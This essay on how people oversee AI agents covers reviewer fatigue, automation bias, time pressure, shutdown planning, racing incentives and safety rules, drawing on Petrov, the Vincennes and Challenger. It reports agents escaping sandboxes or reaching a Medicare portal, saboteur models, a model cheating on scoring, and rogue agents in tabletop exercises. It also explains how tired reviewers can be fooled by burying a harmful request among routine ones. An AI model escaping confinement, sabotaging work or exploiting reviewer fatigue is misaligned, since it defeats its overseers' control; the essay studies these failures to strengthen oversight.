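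There is better evidence that skill helps people check an AI's work than that using AI erodes their skill. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people beforehand, one of whom said their coding skills were getting rusty. Mitchell and colleagues cite early studies that also suggest skill loss, but measuring how much skill reviewers lose would require following the same people for years.

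Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn to check an agent's work as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. The coding experiment offers a little evidence for this view. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at finding the defects, so frequent use had apparently not taught them how to check.

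### When more requests catch less

A cautious designer might have an agent ask for approval as often as possible. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this could backfire. A program called a guard lets an agent's low-risk actions go ahead and sends the rest to a human reviewer, who gets tired. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

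r(ℓ) = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The share caught then falls to half by the 50th request and is a fifth from the 65th onward.

Turan ran this model on 125 proposed actions, chosen to include many hard cases:

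| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard would do best to send nearly every action to a reviewer who never tired. If the reviewer does tire, the guard should let about a third through unchecked, even though some of those are dangerous.

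As a simpler case, suppose 10 of the 125 actions are dangerous, the reviewer's capacity is 25, and the guard can narrow the search to 50 actions that include all 10. If the guard sends only those 50, in random order, the reviewer is 87% reliable on average and catches 8.7 of the 10. If it sends all 125, the 75 extra harmless actions take up some of the reviewer's attention, so average reliability falls to 48% and the reviewer catches 4.8.

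But if the guard couldn't tell dangerous actions from harmless ones and picked 50 at random, only 4 dangerous actions would reach the reviewer, who would catch about 3.5 of them. Sending everything would then be better. In this model, cutting the number of requests improves safety only if the guard is good at choosing which ones to cut.

Turan states that this is a simulation and that the fatigue curve is an assumption. One person labelled the actions, and three AI-simulated reviewers who also labelled them agreed only moderately about which were risky. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers dropped by more than two thirds, which gives some support to the assumption that reliability falls steeply. But they caught only about 17% at the start, whereas Turan's simulation assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything. A guard that sends people fewer requests could therefore keep their catch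 rate from falling but still leave it low.

The model also suggests that someone with bad intentions could exploit a tired reviewer by surrounding a harmful request with routine ones. Sending reviewers fewer routine requests also makes this harder, up to a point.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported way to measure how well people check an AI's work is to insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 10, their detection rate for errors of that kind is at least 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The catch rate is far more informative than an approval rate or the reviewer's own confidence, but the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the planted ones.

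It is less clear whether planted errors also keep people alert. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done. The improvement may have come from feedback or from practice. If one correct task is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, an organisation would have to plant errors very often. Mitchell and colleagues, who include planted errors in a long list of remedies, add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

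Rotation and breaks, which are on the same list, address loss of vigilance. There are good reasons for them, but the evidence from work with AI agents is indirect. Their benefit also seems limited, judging by Anthropic's figures. If fresh testers catch 17% of dangerous commands, then replacing each tester before fatigue sets in would keep the rate near 17%. That is about three times the 5% rate, but testers would still miss about five out of six dangerous commands.

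Asking people fewer questions has produced mixed results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to decide on all 18 of an agent's actions approved 40.3% of the requests in which the agent was overreaching. Others first wrote rules for what the agent could always do, could never do or had to ask about. They received only about 11 requests each but approved 66.8% of the overreaching ones. Their rules automatically blocked some overreaching actions, but 60% of all overreaching actions still went ahead. People who write rules may approve more requests because they expect the rules to protect them.

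Anthropic reports that putting the agent in a sandbox cut the number of approval requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. The user no longer needs to judge the actions that would have prompted those requests, because the sandbox limits their effects, provided that someone has set it up correctly and the agent can't get out.

Better ways of asking for approval look promising, but researchers have mostly measured what people choose, not whether they catch more errors. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a request that offered permissions of limited scope, and people chose a limited permission 46.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% for an ordinary request. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions. They clearly engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they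 want the work done differently, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a danger. The agent may also do something different from the plan they approved.

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes has a modest effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of those who received a warning reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. The coding experiment also warned participants about the limits of the supplied tests, and they still missed most of the silent defects. Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the grading study, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail.

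Adding a second reviewer helps less than expected, because people miss the same things. Suppose half of all defects are easy and half are hard, and any reviewer has a 75% chance of catching an easy one and an 8% chance of catching a hard one. One reviewer would miss 58% of the defects. Two would miss 45%, compared with 34% if their misses were unrelated. Even four reviewers would miss 36%, nearly all of them hard.

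People checking after a machine tended to miss the same dangerous commands it did. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, and a check that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Of the 116 commands the check let through, the testers caught 6, or 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

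People check an AI's work much better when they have time, relevant knowledge and a short list of cases that deserve attention. The human reader who identified the saboteur models in the blind audit had all three advantages, which people lack when they have to approve a command within seconds.

Forced independent judgement means that reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. It is meant to reduce automation bias and anchoring. Earlier experiments, cited by both Dissanayake et al. and Mitchell et al., found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, though users tend to dislike such measures. The method could also overcorrect, because people who already give AI advice too little weight, like the radiologists, might hold on to their first answer even more firmly.

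Before looking at an agent's code, a reviewer could read the requirements and write one test for the requirement most likely to go wrong. The successful participants did something close to this, but nobody has yet shown that making everyone do it would make the others equally successful. It also takes too long to do for hundreds of small requests a day. A release committee makes far fewer decisions, so each member could record a probability that the system is unsafe, and the evidence that would change that estimate, before reading the developer's recommendation.

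## Deciding under time pressure

Members of a release committee may have weeks to record their own estimates before they read the developer's, while a team whose agent seems to be breaking into another organisation's computers may have minutes to respond. Commercial deadlines also rush people, but an emergency like this leaves no time to run a new test or ask an outside expert.

### What a short clock does to judgement

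In experiments from the 1980s, the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people under mild time pressure worked faster and looked at less information. Under severe pressure, people also switched to simpler rules for choosing.

Suppose an engineer gets an alert that an agent has connected to an unfamiliar server. With an hour to think, she might consider whether the cause is a legitimate software update, a badly written instruction, a fault in the monitor, a stolen password or an agent escaping its limits. With two minutes, she will probably consider only one or two of these causes and may settle on whichever comes to mind first.

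Time pressure also gives early information more influence. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund reported in 1983 that people judging another person relied more on what they heard first when they were under time pressure. The engineer could therefore react differently to the same event if the alert is headed "possible escape" instead of "unusual traffic".

Time pressure can make people act rashly on the first explanation to end the uncertainty, or it can paralyse them while they wait for a certainty that won't come in time. If the system keeps running until somebody stops it, waiting has the same effect as approving it.

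### Following AI advice in a hurry

Time limits can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed questions were harder, and adjusting for this raises the timed score to 56.5%, so the time limit accounts for about 17 points of the 24-point drop. AI models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

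If time pressure reduces people's accuracy more than the AI's, it makes sense for them to rely on the AI more. But they also risk accepting more of its mistakes.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, measured how far 28 participants moved from their own answer towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The increase is statistically significant but small. If the AI's estimate were 50 points away from theirs, participants would end up 3 points closer to it under time pressure than without it. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so an operator's confidence is not evidence that they checked the AI's answer independently.

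*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* gave people help from a simulated facial recognition system. They followed the system most, and it improved their accuracy most, under the greatest time pressure. Time pressure did not significantly increase how often they accepted the system's errors, but the system made so few that the experiment could easily have missed an increase. At every level of time pressure, people with the system's help were less accurate than the system alone.

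*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. Reconsidering a first answer takes time, which may explain the difference. In another experiment it cites, people under time pressure who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding answered faster than those who decided first, with similar accuracy. Making reviewers commit to their own answer first may therefore be a poor use of very limited time.

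In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made diagnoses with AI support. When the stakes were low, slower participants were less likely to accept correct advice but more likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. When the stakes were higher, slower participants were no longer more likely to keep their correct answer. Since participants chose their own pace, we can't conclude that extra time caused these differences.

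Time pressure probably increases reliance on AI in some tasks, but these experiments don't establish how many more errors people make as a result. They also tested AI only as an adviser, while a team investigating a misbehaving agent may have to judge one AI system using advice from another with similar weaknesses.

### When fast judgement is good

Experts often decide well in seconds. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders made decisions at real fires and found that they rarely compared options. A commander recognised a familiar kind of situation, thought of one suitable action and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan or thought of another.

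Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement. In 2009, he and Klein published a paper on when people should trust intuition. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and that the person must have had long practice with good feedback. People can feel certain when neither condition holds, so confidence alone is not enough reason to trust a judgement.

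A new AI system mostly fails both conditions. OpenAI's staff had seen earlier models stop at the edge of the sandbox, but that experience was a poor guide to the new model, which kept going. Feedback is also slow. OpenAI took weeks to discover that an agent had got into the Medicare portal. Serious incidents are too rare for anyone to have practised on many.

Some parts of the job are still familiar to a security engineer who has handled hundreds of break-ins, such as isolating a computer and choosing which records to save. Her quick judgement therefore deserves more trust on how to contain an agent than on why the agent acted as it did.

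### A false warning in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet centre that received data from early-warning satellites. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. Petrov later said that at first he "couldn't move" (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful account of what followed. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the picture from the satellite's sensors, which they could also see, did not confirm the launches. Petrov told his superiors that he judged the alarm false.

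He explained that a surprise attack was unlikely even in a very tense year and that he expected a real one to involve far more missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier, was not yet reliable.

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system falsely reported a handful of missiles once in 1,000 nights. If every real attack would have appeared as a handful of missiles, the alarm would have raised the chance that an attack was under way to about 1%. If only one real attack in 100 would have looked so small, the chance would have been about 1 in 10,000, before anyone looked at the picture. These figures are invented, but they show how much the chance depends on what a real attack would look like.

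*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over an American missile base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors because the sun, the base and the satellite had lined up that night. As more clouds caught the light, the computer's count of launches rose to five.

Podvig finds that the warning Petrov received had apparently already gone up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, although in the popular version Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping it from his superiors. General Staff officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false. If they had believed it, they would at most have had the leadership issue a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to be transmitted but doesn't launch anything. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig considers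 a catastrophe to have been "extremely unlikely", though he relies on interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories because almost no documents are available.

### A misread aircraft in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's captain, William Rogers, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. He had known of a possible threat for only about four minutes, and the gunboats and a jammed gun took up most of his attention.

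Early in the flight, an operator picked up a single military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the aircraft that had just taken off. The crew had reason to expect a fighter, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) adds that a sailor looked for the flight in the timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark and the flight was 27 minutes late. When one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, the others still believed it was a fighter.

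The military signal never reappeared, and the aircraft's only remaining signal was a civilian one. The ship's radar correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. His own display showed it climbing, and so did the display in front of the officer advising Rogers on air threats, who passed on the reports without looking at it.

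Medical experts who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening misperceive or reject information that doesn't fit. Cox describes a more mechanical error. The computer had changed the aircraft's tracking number, so when Rogers asked about the old one, he got correct information about an American jet descending somewhere else. That could explain one wrong report, but the crew's certainty helps to explain why nobody checked it.

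Rogers had permission to engage at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft emitted no electronic signals typical of a fighter, and his crew kept sending warnings. At about ten miles, he believed he could wait no longer and fired. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had worked out that the aircraft was an airliner. He assumed the crew of the Vincennes had better information from their more advanced radar, so he didn't tell them.

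The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation both thought Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, but they disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude would have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft could still attack.

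Whether the altitude mattered depends on how sure Rogers already was. Suppose that at that range an attacker would be climbing half the time and an airliner 98% of the time. If Rogers was 90% sure of an attack, a correct report that the plane was climbing would have lowered his confidence only to 82%. If he was 60% sure, a correct report would have lowered it to 43%, while a false report of a descent would have raised it to 97%. His decision to hold fire at 20 miles suggests he had real doubts, which favours Crist's view.

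According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had also told the public soon after the shooting that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. A first account can therefore remain wrong after the emergency is over, when people have time to check it.

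### What the two cases support

| | Soviet warning centre, 1983 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Main machine evidence | Missile launches, which was wrong | A climbing aircraft, which was right |
| Human judgement | A false alarm, which was right | An attacking fighter, which was wrong |
| Available check | The satellite picture, which the crew used | The altitude display, which the key officers ignored or misread |
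| If nobody acted at once | Commanders could wait for more evidence | The aircraft would come within range to attack |

For both Petrov and the Vincennes crew, the useful step was to compare the alarming claim with a separate source of information. Petrov's case alone might suggest that operators should distrust machines, but the Vincennes crew needed to look at their machines and believe them. A rule of trusting machines would have led Petrov to report a nuclear attack. On the Vincennes, the comparison would have taken only a glance at a display, so time pressure doesn't fully explain the failure.

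The cases also differ in how much time earlier decisions left people to decide. Soviet planners had chosen a strategy of retaliating after an attack, so a warning did not force anyone to launch. Rogers was under time pressure partly because he had taken his ship towards the gunboats and into Iranian waters, close to a busy airport.

Two famous cases can't show how often operators are right to overrule a machine. Podvig describes other Soviet errors that ended without incident. In 1978, a radar site sent out training data that looked like a missile attack from China, and a command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on alert, and all but one recognised the mistake.

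Even a complete list would be misleading. No country has launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or Russia, so every warning of one was false. An officer who dismissed each warning without checking it would have had a perfect record, but nobody would know how he would have handled a real attack. AI developers will have the same problem if all their early alarms turn out to be harmless.

### Exercises with an uncontrolled AI

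Tabletop exercises, in which people play officials in an invented crisis, give some idea of how officials might respond to an AI that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario at the research organisation RAND. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the US president's senior security advisers.

The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried it out. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

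The players' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from further military action. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. Because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they favoured more aggressive and disruptive measures.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to shut down selected systems but doubted that the government could do it, and they didn't know which systems were most at risk or what harm the shutdowns would cause. Their ideas for attacking the AI agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using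 electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what the public should do, and neither reached agreement on whether civilians should help by destroying machines.

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. Smith and colleagues report common themes but not how many players chose each option. The scenario also revealed the true cause after a week, but a real team might never learn it.

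*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 senior officials each. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed point at which an AI incident became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. The scenario involved misuse, but an incident in which an AI might be out of human control would be at least as hard to classify.

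An exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* comes closer to the decision a developer might face. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company and were asked to respond in real time.

Few results have been published so far compared with the number of games played. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in RAND's programme, whereas the findings about rogue agents come from four runs. Such games help reveal missing tools and unanswered questions, but they can't show whether the players' choices would have worked, or whether the same people would choose as calmly if the deaths were real.

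### Buying time

When time may be short, a team can decide beforehand what will happen if nobody can tell whether an alarm is real. OpenAI's rule, for example, is to pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so that a failure to decide doesn't become approval.

The right default depends on who relies on the system. Suppose, as in the release example, that letting an agent run for another hour gains 1 if it is safe and loses 99 if it isn't. The team should stop the agent if the risk is above 1%. Now suppose the agent schedules emergency care in a hospital, and an abrupt stop would do harm of 20 whether or not the agent is safe. The threshold rises to 21%. A 5% risk would justify stopping the first agent but not the hospital's, unless staff had a tested manual backup that made an abrupt stop much less harmful.

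Often a partial step is better than either continuing or stopping. If cutting the agent's outside connection keeps 90% of its benefit and removes 90% of the possible harm, then at a 5% risk the next hour is worth

0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 9.9 = 0.36

Letting the agent run without limits is worth −4.0, and stopping it is worth 0, ignoring any harm from the stop. To choose the limit, the team has to know that it works. If the limit removes only half the possible harm, the value of limiting the agent falls to −1.6, and the team should stop the agent instead.

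First steps should also be easy to undo. A team can restore a connection or reissue a password within minutes, but it can't recover deleted files or easily withdraw an accusation against a foreign government. The Soviet preliminary command had this advantage over a launch order, because leaders could issue it and still decide not to retaliate.

To contain an agent, people need to know what it can reach and how to cut it off. They don't need to know why it acted as it did, which may take weeks to find out. If the team has to agree on a diagnosis first, the agent keeps its access while they argue. It helps to give containment and diagnosis to different people, so that whoever is restricting the agent doesn't need to defend a theory about it. Somebody should also be responsible for looking for evidence against the team's current explanation, a job nobody on the Vincennes did effectively.

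A hasty shutdown can destroy the evidence needed to diagnose what went wrong. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, and deleting an agent's workspace may remove files and messages that show what it was doing. Without this evidence, investigators may not be able to replay the incident or test a new safeguard against it. If it is safe to wait, the team should cut the agent's connections first, save its state and records, and only then end the process. When people are in immediate danger, stopping the harm matters more than preserving evidence.

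Computer security teams have long faced this choice. A 2012 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, tells them to consider both preserving evidence and keeping services available when they choose how to contain a break-in. It also warns that disconnecting a computer from the network may trigger malicious software to destroy data. Teams that run AI agents can rehearse a shutdown on a harmless system, measure how long it takes, and check which records survived and which services failed.

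## Pressure from rivals, and rules set in advance

Rehearsing a shutdown is useful only if people are willing to order one. Organisations are often unwilling, even with plenty of time to decide, because stopping would break a schedule or let a competitor get ahead. Many small decisions can also add up to a risk that nobody there would have accepted all at once.

### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

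The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The morning was unusually cold, and rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the engineers' reasoning. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

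Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, later told the official inquiry that contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening he felt they had to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. When the evidence is too thin to prove either claim, the side with the burden of proof loses.

The evidence that cold made seal damage more likely was stronger than it looked that evening. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and one of those had taken place at 75°F, so cold didn't look decisive. When the inquiry added the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. That figure somewhat overstates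 the evidence, because the inquiry could choose the dividing line after seeing the results. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, estimated the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 13% or more at the launch temperature of 31°F, and about 2% at 60°F.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA was still flying with these seals. The design allowed for no damage to them. When engineers first found damage, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that enough of the seal was left and classified the risk as acceptable. They then compared each new case with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people reached a disastrous decision by following NASA's procedures. When engineers argued against the launch the night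 before, they were contradicting years of documents that they had helped to write.

Critics think this account excuses too much. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in 1999 that it attributes to culture what was an exercise of power, since the engineers saw the danger and managers overrode them. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project and refused to approve the launch, said that nobody had qualified the booster for use below 40°F, which would mean the managers did break a rule.

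These explanations call for different remedies. A drifting organisation needs to compare each anomaly with its original standard. If managers can override everyone who sees the danger, somebody outside their control needs the power to stop the launch, because comparing more carefully won't help.

An AI developer could drift in the same way if its agents kept escaping their sandboxes, its staff repaired each gap, and nothing bad happened. A run of harmless escapes would be weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had returned from all 24 of its earlier flights, but by the rule for clean records, its failure rate could still have been as high as about 12%.

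### The most optimistic judge

Competition adds a problem that careful people inside one company can't solve. Suppose five developers have similar systems, all of them unsafe, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The first developer to release a system is likely to be the one that most overestimated its safety. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each developer independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. To keep that chance at 1% with five developers, each would need an error rate of about 0.2%.

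Developers often rely on the same tests and theories, so their errors are not independent. If all five always err together, the chance that at least one releases falls to 10%. In an intermediate case, each developer's 10% chance of error includes a 5% chance of an error that misleads everyone, and the rest comes from separate errors.

| Developers who wrongly judge the system safe | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
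|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Shared errors reduce the danger from a single overly optimistic developer, but they also make agreement among developers much less reassuring. A rule that nobody releases the system unless a majority judges it safe would cut the risk from 41% to 0.9% if the five developers' errors were independent, but would not reduce it if all five had relied on the same faulty test.

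Sharing evidence is better than sharing only the method of testing. Suppose each developer correctly judges whether a system is safe 90% of the time. One developer judges its system safe, then learns that the other four have judged theirs unsafe. The "unsafe" judgements outnumber the "safe" one by three, and each has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the combined ratio is 729. This raises an initial risk of 5% to 97%, and the first developer should change its mind. But this works only if it knows why the others are waiting, because a competitor that is behind schedule provides no evidence of danger.

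Developers also face pressure to release systems that they correctly judge to be risky. A common argument is that if a careful company holds back, a more reckless one will release something worse. In the release example, releasing at a 5% risk is worth −4.0 to everyone combined. If a rival's system carries a 10% risk and the same stakes, its release is worth −9.0. The careful company does better by going first if this would keep the rival's system off the market and the rival would otherwise have more than a 44% chance of releasing it. If the rival would release its system anyway, going first adds a second danger. Supporters of racing therefore need to show that the leader's product would displace the rival's.

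Making a system safer can also lead to a worse result, which Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call the "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A developer that bears only 10 of the 99 units of harm will release at any risk below about 9%. At a 15% risk it does not release, and nobody is harmed. If safety research lowers the risk to 5%, the developer releases, and everyone combined is worse off by 4.0 units. The research benefits the public only once it brings the risk below 1%. To prevent this, Guest and colleagues suggest letting regulators block releases that are too risky for society, and limiting how many organisations can release alone, partly by protecting model weights from theft.

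### Triggers and waivers

A fixed trigger is a rule that people will take a specified action if they observe a specified result. They set it before the evidence arrives, and before a deadline or a rival gives them a reason to reinterpret that evidence. The rule also protects staff who want to stop, because they can point to what was agreed instead of having to win an argument on the spot.

A rule of this kind can be useful even if it is often wrong. In the release example, preventing one release at a 5% risk gains 4.0, while holding back a safe system loses 1. The rule could hold back almost four safe systems for every such release it prevented and still do more good than harm. If the possible harm were smaller, the rule would have to be much more accurate.

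In July 1985, after serious damage to the shuttle's seals on an earlier flight, NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's. Thiokol's senior staff told the inquiry that they hadn't known about the constraint. A rule set in advance is weak protection if the person under pressure to meet the schedule can lift it alone, without telling the people who would object.

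The case for discretion is that people have to choose the threshold when they know least. A rule based on a 40-hour time horizon would have restricted GPT-5.6 Sol under one way of scoring its cheating but not under another. If a threshold is so low that harmless systems keep reaching it, people get used to waiving the rule. If it is too high, or measures the wrong thing, a dangerous system may never reach it, and staff may take that as approval.

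One compromise is to let people change the rule but make it hard to do so for a case already in front of them. A developer could revise its thresholds on fixed dates, apply the changes only to later models, and let someone outside the project decide on waivers and publish the reasons. The developer could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't change a threshold for a model that had already crossed it.

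### Anthropic drops its pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy replaces the pledge with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

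Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company, it added, probably could not provide some of the safeguards in its earlier policy, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

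Measurement is difficult, as the company's own "cannot rule out" decision about Claude Opus 4 shows. That difficulty justifies a better rule for unclear results, but it doesn't justify dropping the pause. The argument about competitors needs the same support as the general argument for racing. A pause by one company does little for the public if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous system, but it still removes one possible source of disaster.

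Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, told Time magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm, much as Vaughan described at NASA. The new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest. Amodei has since said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that would require it to pause.

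People outside the company also learned how little a voluntary pledge can bind. If a developer can repeal a rule when it becomes inconvenient, others can learn from the rule what the developer intends now, but little about what it will do later. Punishing every revision would lead companies to promise less or more vaguely. A contract or law avoids the problem of easy repeal, since the company can't change it alone.

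### Written arguments for safety

A safety case requires more judgement than a trigger does. The developer must support a claim, such as "this agent cannot do serious harm during this training run", with an argument and evidence. The argument might be that the agent lacks the necessary skills, that its environment would contain it, or that it is disposed to behave well. Whoever approves the case can then challenge a particular step of the argument.

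The burden of proof rests on whoever wants to proceed, whereas Lund had to prove the case against launching Challenger. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, which makes sense because an agent can do harm before release.

If a case needs five independent premises to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. If it relies instead on three independent barriers, any one of which would prevent the harm, and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1%. A reviewer should therefore find out whether the parts of the case back each other up or must all hold, and whether one fault could defeat several barriers at once.

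A safety case can also be prepared as a formality. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had missed dangers that careful work would have revealed. He proposed the name "risk case" to draw attention to what could go wrong. AI developers could also pay a separate team to write the best case against approval.

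### Pausing together

Coordinated pausing directly addresses the risk that the developer most optimistic about safety will continue when others would stop. Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) describes a version from Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his co-authors. Developers would test their models for specific dangerous capabilities. If one model failed, every frontier developer would pause until they had understood and dealt with the danger. Unlike the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested, these pauses would begin only after evidence of danger, would have no arbitrary length, and could happen many times.

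If any failed test stops everyone, the most pessimistic judge decides for the whole group. Suppose five developers test similar safe systems, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Requiring two failed tests lowers the chance of a needless stop to 2.3%. If the systems are unsafe and each test has a 90% chance of detecting this, the two-failure rule would miss the danger only about once in 2,200 cases. These figures assume the tests' errors are independent, so the second test should use a different method where possible.

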